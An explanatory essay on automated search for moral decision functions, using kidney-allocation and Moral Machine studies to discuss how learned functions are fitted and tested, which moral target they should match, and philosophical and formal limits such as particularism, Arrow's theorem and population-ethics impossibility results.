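# Automated search for moral decision functions, and how to tell whether the result matches the values intended

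## What a moral decision function is and how a search for one works

A moral decision function is a procedure that takes a described case and returns a moral verdict, a ranking or a score. For one such case, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant and had waited seven. The volunteers also saw each patient's obesity level and expected working hours. They chose Patient A in 63.2% of their answers. For another pair, where one patient led on years gained, dependants and waiting time, they chose the same patient in 99.2% of their answers.

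One function for this task gives each patient 1 point per year gained, 4 per dependant and 3 per year waited (weights invented for illustration), then adds up the points. A scores 48 and B scores 45, so A gets the kidney. Another function compares waiting times first, uses dependants to break a tie, and uses years gained if the patients are still tied. It gives the kidney to B. Boerstler and colleagues wrote a ranked list of rules like this one to simulate a perfectly consistent participant.

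Both functions are short enough to write by hand. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into software, have increasingly used computers to write such functions. People supply judgements about cases, and a program searches a set of possible functions for one that fits those judgements. It is much harder to tell whether the resulting function matches the values those people intended.

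### The four parts of a search

Any such search has a target, a candidate set, a body of cases and a fit criterion. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, state the search formally for choices between two options. A person's response function H takes two patients, x₁ and x₂, and returns the probability that the person picks x₁. Nobody can observe H directly. Researchers have only a dataset S of answered comparisons (x₁, x₂, r), where r is 1 if the person picked x₁ and 0 otherwise. They choose a class of models 𝓗 and look for the member with the smallest total loss, a number that grows as a model's predictions depart from the answers:

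Ĥ = the h in 𝓗 that minimises Σ loss(h(x₁, x₂), r), summed over S

H is the target, the values or judgements that the function should reproduce. 𝓗 is the candidate set, all the functions the search can return. S contains the cases, and the loss is the fit criterion, which ranks the candidates. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Pedro Domingos divides a learning program into representation, evaluation and optimisation, which correspond to the candidate set, the fit criterion and the method for searching the set. The target is not in this list because no part of the program contains it.

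A change to any of the four can move the kidney from A to B.

The target may be one person's judgement, a majority's, or something that no survey records directly. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant and compared the models' predictions over all 5.76 million patient pairs that the features allow. With random forests (models that pool the votes of many decision trees), two participants' models agreed on 73.4% of pairs on average. The least similar two agreed on 49.8%, about the rate expected by chance. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) note that people can answer the same dilemma differently depending on how it is described, which raises a further choice between copying this effect to mirror human judgement and avoiding it to judge coherently.

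The set of candidate functions can determine the result before anyone has answered a question. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study of kidney choices with two features, assumes that each participant prefers the patient with the greater life expectancy with probability p, and otherwise the one with more dependants. Patient A has both the greater life expectancy and more dependants, so every value of p returns A. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. A richer candidate set can include functions that work this way. If the invented weights give 4 points for having any dependants, A's score falls to 44 and B's stays at 45, which puts B ahead.

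Real data also show that the result depends on which set of functions the researcher searches. Cousins and colleagues fitted three types of model to the same answers from one participant, P4. A logistic classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, reached an accuracy of 0.76. In it, dependants and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. Their own model, which can apply a curve or a cutoff to each feature before adding, reached 0.78. In that model, years gained counted only for patients without dependants, and the step from no dependants to one mattered far more than the step from one to two. A decision tree reached 0.70 and captured part of this pattern.

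Suppose the two patients in every survey pair have waited equally long. The answers then give no information about w, the weight on a year of waiting, so every value of w fits them equally well. This is a small instance of underdetermination, in which several functions fit all the evidence. The choice between A and B still depends on w, because A's lead over B is 9 − 2w. A wins if w is below 4.5, and B wins if it is above. The range of values tested also matters. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) warns against using its own weights in a real exchange, partly because its survey tested too few values of each attribute, with only two for age.

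The fit criterion determines which mistakes count most. For example, two candidates might be compared on ten cases. The bold candidate gives the patient whom the person chose a probability of 99% in nine cases and 1% in the tenth. The cautious one gives the chosen patient 80% in eight cases and 45% in the other two. The bold candidate makes more correct predictions, nine to eight. But the cautious one does better on cross-entropy, a common loss that adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities, scoring 3.4 against 4.7, where lower is better. The two may well give different answers about A and B. In practice the effect of the criterion can be slight. When Cousins and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with hinge loss, which penalises a candidate unless the chosen patient leads by a set margin, average accuracy went from 0.90 to 0.89 in one of their two kidney datasets and stayed at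 0.90 in the other.

### Verdicts, rankings and scores

A verdict between A and B is enough to allocate one kidney or to filter actions by permitting or forbidding them, but it doesn't show whether the decision was close.

A ranking orders a whole waiting list, so a hospital knows whom to approach if the first patient falls ill. Pairwise choices do not always produce a ranking. Someone may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking fits all three choices. Ten patients make 45 pairs, and without further assumptions each pair must be judged separately. Under Cousins and colleagues' definition of transitivity, the comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the comparison of A with C. If preferences are transitive in this sense, nine comparisons can determine the other 36.

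Scores allow more still: they can flag close calls, or weigh one set of transplants against another. A kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, needs something of this sort, because its algorithm chooses among whole sets of swaps. But a score that comes from choices needs care. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two scores:

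P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If option A scores 3 points higher than option B, it has a 95% chance of being chosen. Dividing all the weights by ten reduces the lead to 0.3 and the chance to 57%, but every verdict stays the same. How consistently people answer determines the scale of the weights. Interpreting a score as the amount of good at stake, and using it to weigh one patient against two, requires a further assumption that cannot be derived from the choices alone.

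### Training cases and held-out cases

Training cases are the judged cases that the search uses to compare candidates. Held-out cases are judged cases that the researchers use only to test the result.

A function that fits the training cases well is easy to find. A participant who completed every session for Boerstler and colleagues gave 600 answers, which cover at most about one in ten thousand of the possible pairs. A table that stores those answers, and returns the left-hand patient for any other pair, fits a consistent participant's answers perfectly but does no better than chance on new pairs. Domingos calls testing on the training data the most common mistake among beginners, and notes that it can mislead even when the answers contain no errors. A good fit means less when the candidate set is more flexible, because some function in the set will match almost any answers.

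Cousins and colleagues therefore trained each participant's model on 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this twenty times. Their best models predicted about 90% of the held-out choices. Decision trees predicted 83% in one dataset and 79% in the other. These figures are reliable only if the search doesn't use the test answers. A researcher who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the held-out cases for training.

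Even a clean test can miss errors, because the held-out answers come from the same people, who looked at the same kind of screen. If they all misread "years gained", the misreading is in both halves of the data, and a function that copies it scores higher on the test.

### From hand-written theories to language models

Most early systems did not search for a decision function. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems and found that most worked from the top down, meaning that a programmer took an ethical theory and coded it. Jeremy, from 2004, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. It calculated the utility of each option and chose the option with the highest. Its companion W.D. followed W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties that can outweigh one another. The user entered how far each action satisfied or violated each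 duty, and the program chose the action with the highest weighted sum.

Learning from cases has roots in the 1990s, when Truth-Teller compared dilemmas about whether to lie, and grew in the 2000s. SIROCCO (2003) matched new problems in engineering ethics to decided ones. MedEthEx, a medical advice system that experts trained, appeared in 2006, as did Marcello Guarini's neural networks, which learned to classify cases of acting and failing to act. GenEth (2014) derived explicit principles from experts' solutions. Still, only about a tenth of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues relied purely on learning, and over half had an informal evaluation or none.

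From 2018 the judgements came from large numbers of the public. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues learned models of people's ethical choices and combined them into a collective decision. The largest source was the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports that the game collected roughly forty million decisions from over two hundred countries. The kidney studies are much smaller, but researchers question each person many times, so they can fit one function per person.

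All of these needed someone to turn each situation into a list of features first. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues judged that the technology of the time could not use natural language as input. Language models removed that obstacle. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a model trained to judge situations, and reported that it handled new situations well while off-the-shelf models did badly. More recent work has given language models kidney dilemmas, as in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), or used the models inside a larger search. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) combines a language model with a clustering method. Using 101 people's judgements of 300 scenarios, the method groups scenarios that share an action, such as punching someone, by whether people blame or support the action in that scenario.

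### Two ways to fail

A search failure occurs when a search misses the best-fitting candidate in its set. If the search finds that candidate but it is not what anyone intended, the result is a mismatch. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh's *Program Synthesis*, a survey of methods that write programs automatically from a specification, identifies both sources of trouble: an enormous space of programs and ambiguity in what the user wants.

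Search failures are the easier of the two to deal with. Finding a candidate that scores better on the fit criterion reveals a search failure, and faster computers and better algorithms make such failures rarer. For a set as small as the one with the single parameter p, a program can try a fine grid of values.

A mismatch leaves no such trace. Cousins and colleagues built artificial decision-makers whose rules they knew. One gave a point for the greater gain in years, a point for having any dependants and a point for more than six years of waiting, then added random noise. (A and B tie under this rule, with two points each.) The logistic classifier, which had the wrong structure, predicted its choices with 74% accuracy, while the model that could represent the thresholds, which had roughly the right structure, reached 76%. The researchers could tell which structure was closer because they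 had written the rule, but nobody has a real participant's rule to compare.

More data and computing power would close that particular gap but would not remove the problem. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), imagines having unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it a wide open problem how to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces their mistakes along with their values. Separating the two requires an account of which answers are mistakes, and accuracy can't be used to choose that account because a model is most accurate when it copies everything.

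Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a learned function can overrule some of its training cases and that pooling many people's views may cancel out individual errors. But pooling only helps with errors that differ from person to person, not with an error that most people share. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of slavery, which was once widely accepted. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) concludes that tests built on dilemmas measure how well a machine agrees with some set of humans on average, not how ethical it is.

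How much this matters depends on the aim. If the aim is only to predict what a participant will say next week, held-out answers test the prediction fairly directly. Christiano also grants that inference works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. A choice between two patients on three features might be such a domain, but we cannot tell from the volunteers' answers alone.

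## Deciding what the function should match

A function fitted to survey answers might rank a heavy drinker below an otherwise identical patient. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on what the function is meant to match. Researchers have four main choices: people's current judgements, expert consensus, the judgements people would make after ideal reflection, and a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

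### Four possible targets

If the function should match people's present judgements, it errs only where its verdict differs from theirs. If most volunteers would pass over the drinker, the low ranking is correct by this standard, even if it is unfair. Noothigattu and colleagues took this approach because there is no agreed set of ethical principles to put into a machine. Public judgements are also easy to collect, and an institution that follows them can claim some democratic authority. The main objection is that a whole population can be wrong, as many were about slavery. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) also argue against copying human judgements, because people judge with limited time, information and attention, and a system that imitates them may take on those limits. They point to experiments in which adults under mental load judged more by outcomes and less by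 intentions, much as children do. A function fitted to hurried answers would copy that shift.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who developed GenEth, prefer to match the function to a consensus of ethicists, and would let machines act on their own only where ethicists agree. The function then errs when it departs from the agreed verdict, regardless of public opinion. This standard suits fields such as medicine, where professionals have argued over similar cases for decades. But it gives no guidance where the experts are divided, and choosing the experts already requires a view of what good moral judgement is.

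A third group of philosophers appeals to what people would judge under better conditions. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral claims are about how an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and consistent would react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Suppose the volunteers would stop penalising the drinker once they learned how much genes affect drinking. On this view, the function is wrong today even if it predicts every answer they now give. But nobody can carry out the reflection. Its result may depend on what counts as being better informed, or on the order in which people meet the arguments, and two people might reflect perfectly and still disagree. Some researchers try to model a modest version of the process, reflective equilibrium, in which people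 revise their principles and their particular judgements in light of each other.

For moral realists such as G. E. Moore and, more recently, Russ Shafer-Landau, even ideal agreement does not make a verdict true. A function is wrong when its verdict is false, even if everyone endorses that verdict. This is the most natural way to understand the thought that slavery was wrong even when nearly everyone accepted it. The main objection is that researchers cannot compare a function with the moral truth directly, only with somebody's judgements. A realist and someone who thinks the function should match present judgements may therefore run the same survey and the same search, but they will disagree about what the result shows. For the realist, 90% accuracy on held-out cases is evidence of success only to the extent that the volunteers' judgements are reliable.

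### From what people judge to what is right

David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Someone takes the same step when they conclude that Patient A should get the kidney because a function predicts that 95% of people would choose Patient A. The conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that most people choose rightly in cases of this kind. More predictions, or more accurate ones, cannot supply that premise, because they only describe what people choose. For example, a search run in a society that accepts slavery and another run among that society's abolitionists could both produce functions with 100% accuracy, even though the two functions would contradict each other.

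One way to close the gap is to define "right" in terms of something observable. The classic objection is Moore's open question argument, from 1903. If "right" simply meant "approved by most people", then someone who knew that most people approve of an action could not sensibly ask whether it was right, just as no one can sensibly ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people do ask this, and the question seems meaningful. The argument counts against such definitions, but rightness could still turn out to be the same thing as some natural property, because some true identities are not obvious from the words. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists established that it is.

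How much the gap matters depends on what moral judgements are. It is smallest for a relativist who holds that "wrong" means "condemned by my society", because an accurate model of what a society condemns is then an accurate model of what is wrong for that society. This view also implies that the first abolitionists were mistaken by definition. If moral claims are about how an ideal observer would judge, as Firth held, the gap is between actual and ideal judges, and people's present judgements are partial evidence of what an ideal judge would conclude. There is a similar gap in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A survey can measure which principles people reject, but not whether they are reasonable to reject them.

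Other positions also close the gap, but relativism is the only one of these views that lets a researcher infer what is right from an accurate prediction of what people say. If "morally right" just means "maximises happiness", facts about happiness settle every moral question, and people's verdicts matter only as clues to what makes them happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), no reductive definition of this sort has come close to being widely accepted. R. M. Hare took moral judgements to be prescriptions, which have no fact to match, but he held that a person who makes one must be willing to apply it to every relevantly similar case, so a function could still fail by being inconsistent. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts, but that there are no moral facts. That leaves nothing for the fourth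 target to refer to, and the other three have to be defended on practical grounds.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

A researcher can settle on a target and still find that no finite set of rules reproduces it. In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to general principles. A kind person reliably sees what a situation requires, for example that they should miss a party to comfort a friend in trouble. McDowell denies that this ability amounts to applying a principle, such as "one should comfort friends in trouble", to the facts of the case. He argues that however carefully someone writes their outlook down as a code, applying it mechanically will sometimes give results that they think are wrong. This can happen even if they haven't changed their mind, because the code didn't fully capture their outlook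 in the first place.

McDowell argues that moral verdicts can be consistent with one another even without a rule. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then continues 1,004, 1,008. Everything up to 1,000 fitted the rule as we understand it. Any finite run of answers is compatible with a later departure, so we can never infer from the answers a mental mechanism that guarantees the rest of the series. We are still right to be confident that people will write 1,002 after 1,000, but that confidence rests on shared reactions to what counts as doing the same thing again. If arithmetic depends on such reactions, moral judgement is not defective for depending on them too.

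Children learn to judge new cases from a few examples and some explanation of why each was the right thing to do. If moral knowledge were a universal formula, they would have to guess it from very little. McDowell finds it easier to believe that teaching adjusts sensitivities children already share with their teachers as human beings. A search program that starts from a few hundred survey answers also has few examples to learn from, but it lacks those shared sensitivities. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may have some of them.

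McDowell's account of courage also bears on the form of the function. When a brave person stays to help others in danger, McDowell holds that the risk is silenced, meaning that in that situation it is no reason to leave, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it subtracts the same amount for danger in every case. A program can set the weight to zero under stated conditions, but McDowell thinks nobody can state all the conditions in advance.

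Jonathan Dancy built a more radical position, moral particularism, on a similar observation. In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy (2004) holds that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another, a view called the holism of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* introduces it with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. Reasons for action work the same way. If an action is illegal, that is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it when the point is to protest against the law.

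Holism threatens two kinds of moral principle. An absolute principle, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong", determines whether an action is wrong overall. A contributory principle, such as "breaking a promise always counts against an action", determines only how one feature counts, and other features may outweigh it. W. D. Ross rejected absolute principles but kept contributory ones. A scoring function that gives 4 points per dependant in every case has the form of a contributory principle, so Dancy's argument, if it works, applies to the most common kind of learned moral function.

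The argument from holism does not apply to every kind of rule. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, among others, reply that rules can describe how reasons vary with context. A funny remark may be worth making unless it is offensive, and its humour may count only if the audience is receptive. A rule can include both conditions, as in the flexible model of participant P4's kidney choices, where having dependants stops years gained from counting as a reason. Particularists answer that if holism is true, a rule that covered every case would be what Dancy calls a "cosmic accident". The dispute is then about whether anyone has grounds to expect such a rule, rather than whether one could exist.

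To rule out a decision function, the particularist needs the stronger claim that no finite expression captures how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Selim Berker has argued that this claim undermines particularism. A reason is something that counts in favour of an action, and Berker sees no clear sense in "counting in favour" if nothing systematic connects the reasons to the verdict. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies a practical drawback as well, that verdicts are harder to predict from particularist reasons than from principles.

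The most direct argument that there must be a pattern comes from language. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with someone who judges an action wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Each change comes from new descriptive information. Words apply to things because of how the things are, and people learn "right" from a limited number of examples and then use it for new cases. If right actions had nothing descriptive in common, learners would have nothing to pick up, and using the word correctly would be no different from using it at random.

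McDowell's account of learning contains a possible answer. What right actions have in common may be visible only to someone with a moral outlook, just as funny remarks may share nothing except being funny. But the learner's brain receives physical inputs and produces a verdict, so at least one finite mechanism maps the descriptions to that person's judgements. McDowell objects to treating this mechanism as an explanation of why the judgements are correct, but does not deny that physiology might predict behaviour. Uncodifiability is therefore less of a problem for the first target than for the last two, because something finite already produces a person's verdicts, while nobody has a comparable guarantee about the verdicts of an ideal judge.

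In *Principled Ethics*, Ridge and McKeever (2006) defend what they call "generalism as a regulative ideal". Their main argument is that a practically wise person can reach moral knowledge in a wide range of new circumstances, which would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons and a finite number of conditions determined, in regular ways, whether they do. Full practical wisdom would then presuppose a set of exceptionless principles, even if the wise person could not recite them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several replies, including that hedged principles may be enough, and that moral wisdom may be a skill that works in many circumstances but fails in utterly novel ones. Someone building a function for one hospital could accept the second reply without much loss, since the function only has to work on the cases that arise there.

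### A mapping that exists and a mapping short enough to find

Nearly all sides accept that moral properties supervene on non-moral ones, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. So if there are correct moral verdicts, there is a function from complete non-moral descriptions to those verdicts. Even particularists can accept this function, but philosophers on both sides of the debate decline to call it a principle, because it may be just an enormous list that includes irrelevant details and explains nothing.

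A search can only find a function that is short enough, and supervenience does not guarantee that such a function exists. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features describe every case. There are then about a billion possible cases, and a function labels each one "permitted" or "forbidden", so the number of possible functions is 2 raised to the power of about a billion. Programs of up to a million bits can compute only a vanishingly small fraction of them. Almost every function takes about as long to state as the full list of verdicts, and only the full list would determine it. If the result of a search also works on new cases, that is some evidence that the judgements it was fitted to are among the rare ones that a short function can describe.

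For small problems, the full list is a real option. The kidney survey allows 5.76 million pairs of patients, so a table with one verdict per pair would take up less than a megabyte. But at ten seconds a pair, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to fill it in. In a domain like this, codifiability in the strict sense is trivial, and the useful question is whether the rest of the verdicts can be inferred from a few hundred answers.

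The table also depends on which features its columns record. Supervenience guarantees the same verdict only when the complete descriptions match, and two patients with identical entries for years gained, dependants and waiting time can differ in ways the survey leaves out. For example, one of them may have been promised the kidney. If that matters, no function of the listed features can give the right answer for both patients, however much computing power the search uses.

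### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish running on that input. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses this result to argue against machines that learn their moral principles from examples. Such a machine has to decide whether an action has some moral property while staying consistent with its earlier moral commitments. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the learning machine will reach a decision, and argues from Turing's theorem that nobody can build one.

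Passamonti's example is a military drone with three learned commitments: destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After it has locked on to an airbase, civilians gather nearby, and the drone starts to reassess the strike. If the calculation never ends, the drone carries on and hits the base without having decided to. Passamonti says a human operator would always decide something.

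Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the drone runs only one, and it is easy to prove that many particular programs finish. A weighted sum of eight features takes eight multiplications and some additions. A decision tree ten levels deep needs at most ten tests, and a neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, however hard its weights are to interpret. Passamonti argues that nobody can know whether the machine will answer because its learned knowledge is inscrutable, but that conclusion doesn't follow. Designers can also set a time limit for programs that might keep running, including language models that reason at length. The drone in the example strikes because its designers made striking the default. With a two-second limit and "abort" as the default, it would spare the civilians even if it ran the same endless calculation.

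A decision function only has to return a verdict, whether or not it counts as an agent. A default is enough for that, even if Passamonti could rightly reply that a default is not a decision and that a moral agent has to decide. The comparison with the human operator is also unsupported, because people hesitate until it is too late, and Turing's proof does not show that they are exempt from its limits. Passamonti concedes that the argument leaves many of the drone's decisions computable.

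No computable function can answer some kinds of moral question correctly in every case. Suppose a device will kill someone if a certain program ever finishes. Destroying the device has some drawback, so it is right if the program will finish and wrong otherwise. A function that gave the right verdict for every such device would solve the halting problem, which no computable function can do. Limiting the number of steps removes the difficulty, because a computer can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that long.

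Long-run consequences raise a more ordinary version of the problem. Kanwal and colleagues define the true value of a course of action as the sum of γᵗ × U over all future steps t, where U is the welfare at that step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. No one can add up an infinite series of predictions, so a real evaluator stops after H steps. If welfare has an upper and lower limit, the part left out is at most γ^(H+1) of the largest possible total. With γ at 0.9, an evaluator who looks 50 steps ahead misses at most half of one per cent. With γ at 0.999, the same evaluator could miss up to 95%. How much the limit on computation matters therefore depends on how much weight the distant future should get, which is a moral question.

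### Merging several people's judgements

If the function should match the judgements of several people who disagree, someone has to combine those judgements, and majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one volunteer ranks three patients in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three volunteers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

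Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any method that accepts whatever rankings people submit, for three or more options, and always returns a complete and transitive group ranking. The method cannot meet all of the following conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
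- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Practical methods most often give up the second condition. Suppose three volunteers rank the patients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and each ranking gives 2 points to the first patient, 1 to the second and none to the third. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C dies and leaves the list, A beats B by three votes to two, even though no volunteer has changed their mind about A and B. Some hospitals might accept this, but a patient's family would want an explanation.

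Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not be a problem for AI systems, because it depends on treating different people's preferences as incomparable and on the need to give voters an incentive to be honest. Arrow's proof doesn't involve incentives, which are the subject of a related theorem about strategic voting. The point about comparability is sound, because a method that measures how strongly each person prefers each option on a common scale can add up the strengths and always get a ranking.

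Learned scores look like such strengths, but their scale also reflects how consistently each person answers. If a steady volunteer's weights come out ten times as large as a wavering volunteer's, adding their scores gives the steady volunteer ten times the influence, even without evidence that they care more. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range removes that effect by assuming that everyone cares equally. Either choice is a normative assumption that the answers neither support nor refute. If the hospital only chooses between two patients at a time, it can avoid the issue by taking a majority vote.

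### Conditions that no function can satisfy together

Conflict can also arise inside one person's convictions. Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, has the clearest proofs. Derek Parfit noticed that if only total welfare matters, then for any large population of very happy people there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any ranking based on welfare that satisfies three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. Eckersley sets out a simpler theorem, also by Arrhenius, with four conditions:

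- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take a group at a high level of welfare and any two lower levels. If enough people at the lowest level join the group, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
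- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone who exists better off and adding further people with positive welfare does not make things worse.

The numbers in the following example are only for illustration, with 1, 2 and 3 counting as very low welfare.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| W | 1 million people at welfare 100 |
| X | the same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 |
| Y | 100 million people at 2 |
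| Z | 100 million people at 3 |

Let W be the population that Quality requires to exist. Everyone in W is better off in X, which also adds lives worth living, so X is at least as good as W by Dominance Addition. Y is at least as good as X by Inequality Aversion, if 99 million people is enough. Z is better than Y by Egalitarian Dominance, so Z is better than W. But everyone in Z has very low welfare, and Quality requires W to be at least as good as Z. Therefore, no transitive ranking satisfies all four conditions.

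The function must violate at least one of these conditions. A function that adds up welfare violates Quality and implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which J. L. Mackie, Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö were prepared to accept. A function that averages welfare violates Dominance Addition, since the average falls from 100 in W to 2 in X. One could reject Inequality Aversion and hold that no number of small gains to the worse off makes up for the loss of the best lives. A function that only compares pairs can violate transitivity, but it could then rank Z above Y, Y above X, X above W and W above Z.

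Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not avoid every impossibility theorem. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves one from weaker conditions, replacing Quality with a condition that is much harder to reject. The new condition implies that, in at least some cases, no number of barely good lives can make up for a group of terrible ones. A function that adds up welfare breaks this condition too, because it lets enough barely good lives outweigh any number of terrible ones, however terrible they are. The proof assumes that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Some philosophers deny this, and rank enough excellent lives above any number of poor ones.

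Letting the ranking be incomplete does not help by itself either. Arrhenius's proof holds even if some populations cannot be compared, because its conditions require particular comparisons. Eckersley proposes relaxing those conditions so that the function can return "undecided" where they would otherwise require a definite answer. At least two comparisons in the cycle have to stay undecided, because if only the comparison of W with Z is left open, the other three still imply that Z is better than W.

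Eckersley also considers functions that return a probability that one outcome is better than another. Each complete ranking breaks at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each comparison add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/n or more. For the four populations above, some condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. A system with such probabilities could take the option most likely to be best when its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask a person.

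Eckersley argues that learning from human judgements does not avoid the problem, because the people who supply the judgements have the same conflicting convictions. If a volunteer's answers follow all four conditions, they form a cycle, and no function that scores each population can satisfy more than three of the conditions. The search will still return a function, and which condition it breaks may depend on how many training cases happened to involve each one.

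Eckersley believes that the conflict already affects present systems, such as tools that allocate medical resources and so trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. The four-condition theorem, however, relies on comparing populations of different and possibly enormous sizes. A function that decides which of two existing patients gets a kidney never has to rank W against Z, but one that sets a country's health policy for the next century might.

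## Gathering judgements and measuring how stable they are

Whichever target researchers choose, they have to work from someone's judgements about particular cases. Before the search starts, they decide whom to ask, which cases to show, which features of each case to describe, whether people may answer "undecided", and how often to repeat a question.

### Whom to ask and which cases to show

The Moral Machine was a website that collected answers from anyone who visited. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and clicked on the outcome they preferred, either the one where the car stayed on course or the one where it swerved. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports roughly forty million decisions from about 2.3 million people.

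These visitors were not a random sample of the world's population. Only 492,921 of them answered optional questions about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these six traits reversed any of the main preferences, so a sample with a different mix of them would probably have changed the strength of the preferences more than their direction. Preferences varied more by country. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, which differed substantially on some key preferences. These countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so a function fitted to the pooled answers would mostly reflect the few countries with the most respondents.

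The kidney researchers paid ordinary people, mostly in the United States, for their judgements. If the target is expert consensus, these are the wrong people to ask. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* summarises earlier research which found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public prefer significantly different policies for allocating organs.

The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of people. Of the 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session, twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: people against pets, more lives against fewer, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, and high against low social status. The thirteenth is completely random. The program also varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether passengers are at risk, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues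 count about 26 million distinct dilemmas, excluding the completely random ones.

Because the program varies these attributes at random, the researchers can estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. Young characters, for example, were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. But this average depends on the mix of dilemmas the program generated. If people favour the young less when the young are jaywalking, a set of dilemmas with more jaywalkers would give a smaller average.

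### Which features to describe

In the Moral Machine, every character in the car's path is certain to die. This keeps the dilemmas simple, but we cannot learn from the answers how people would weigh a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another, which is the more common problem on real roads. People may also use a feature because the survey includes it, when they might otherwise have ignored it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, yet a search based on the Moral Machine's answers will find that age matters a great deal.

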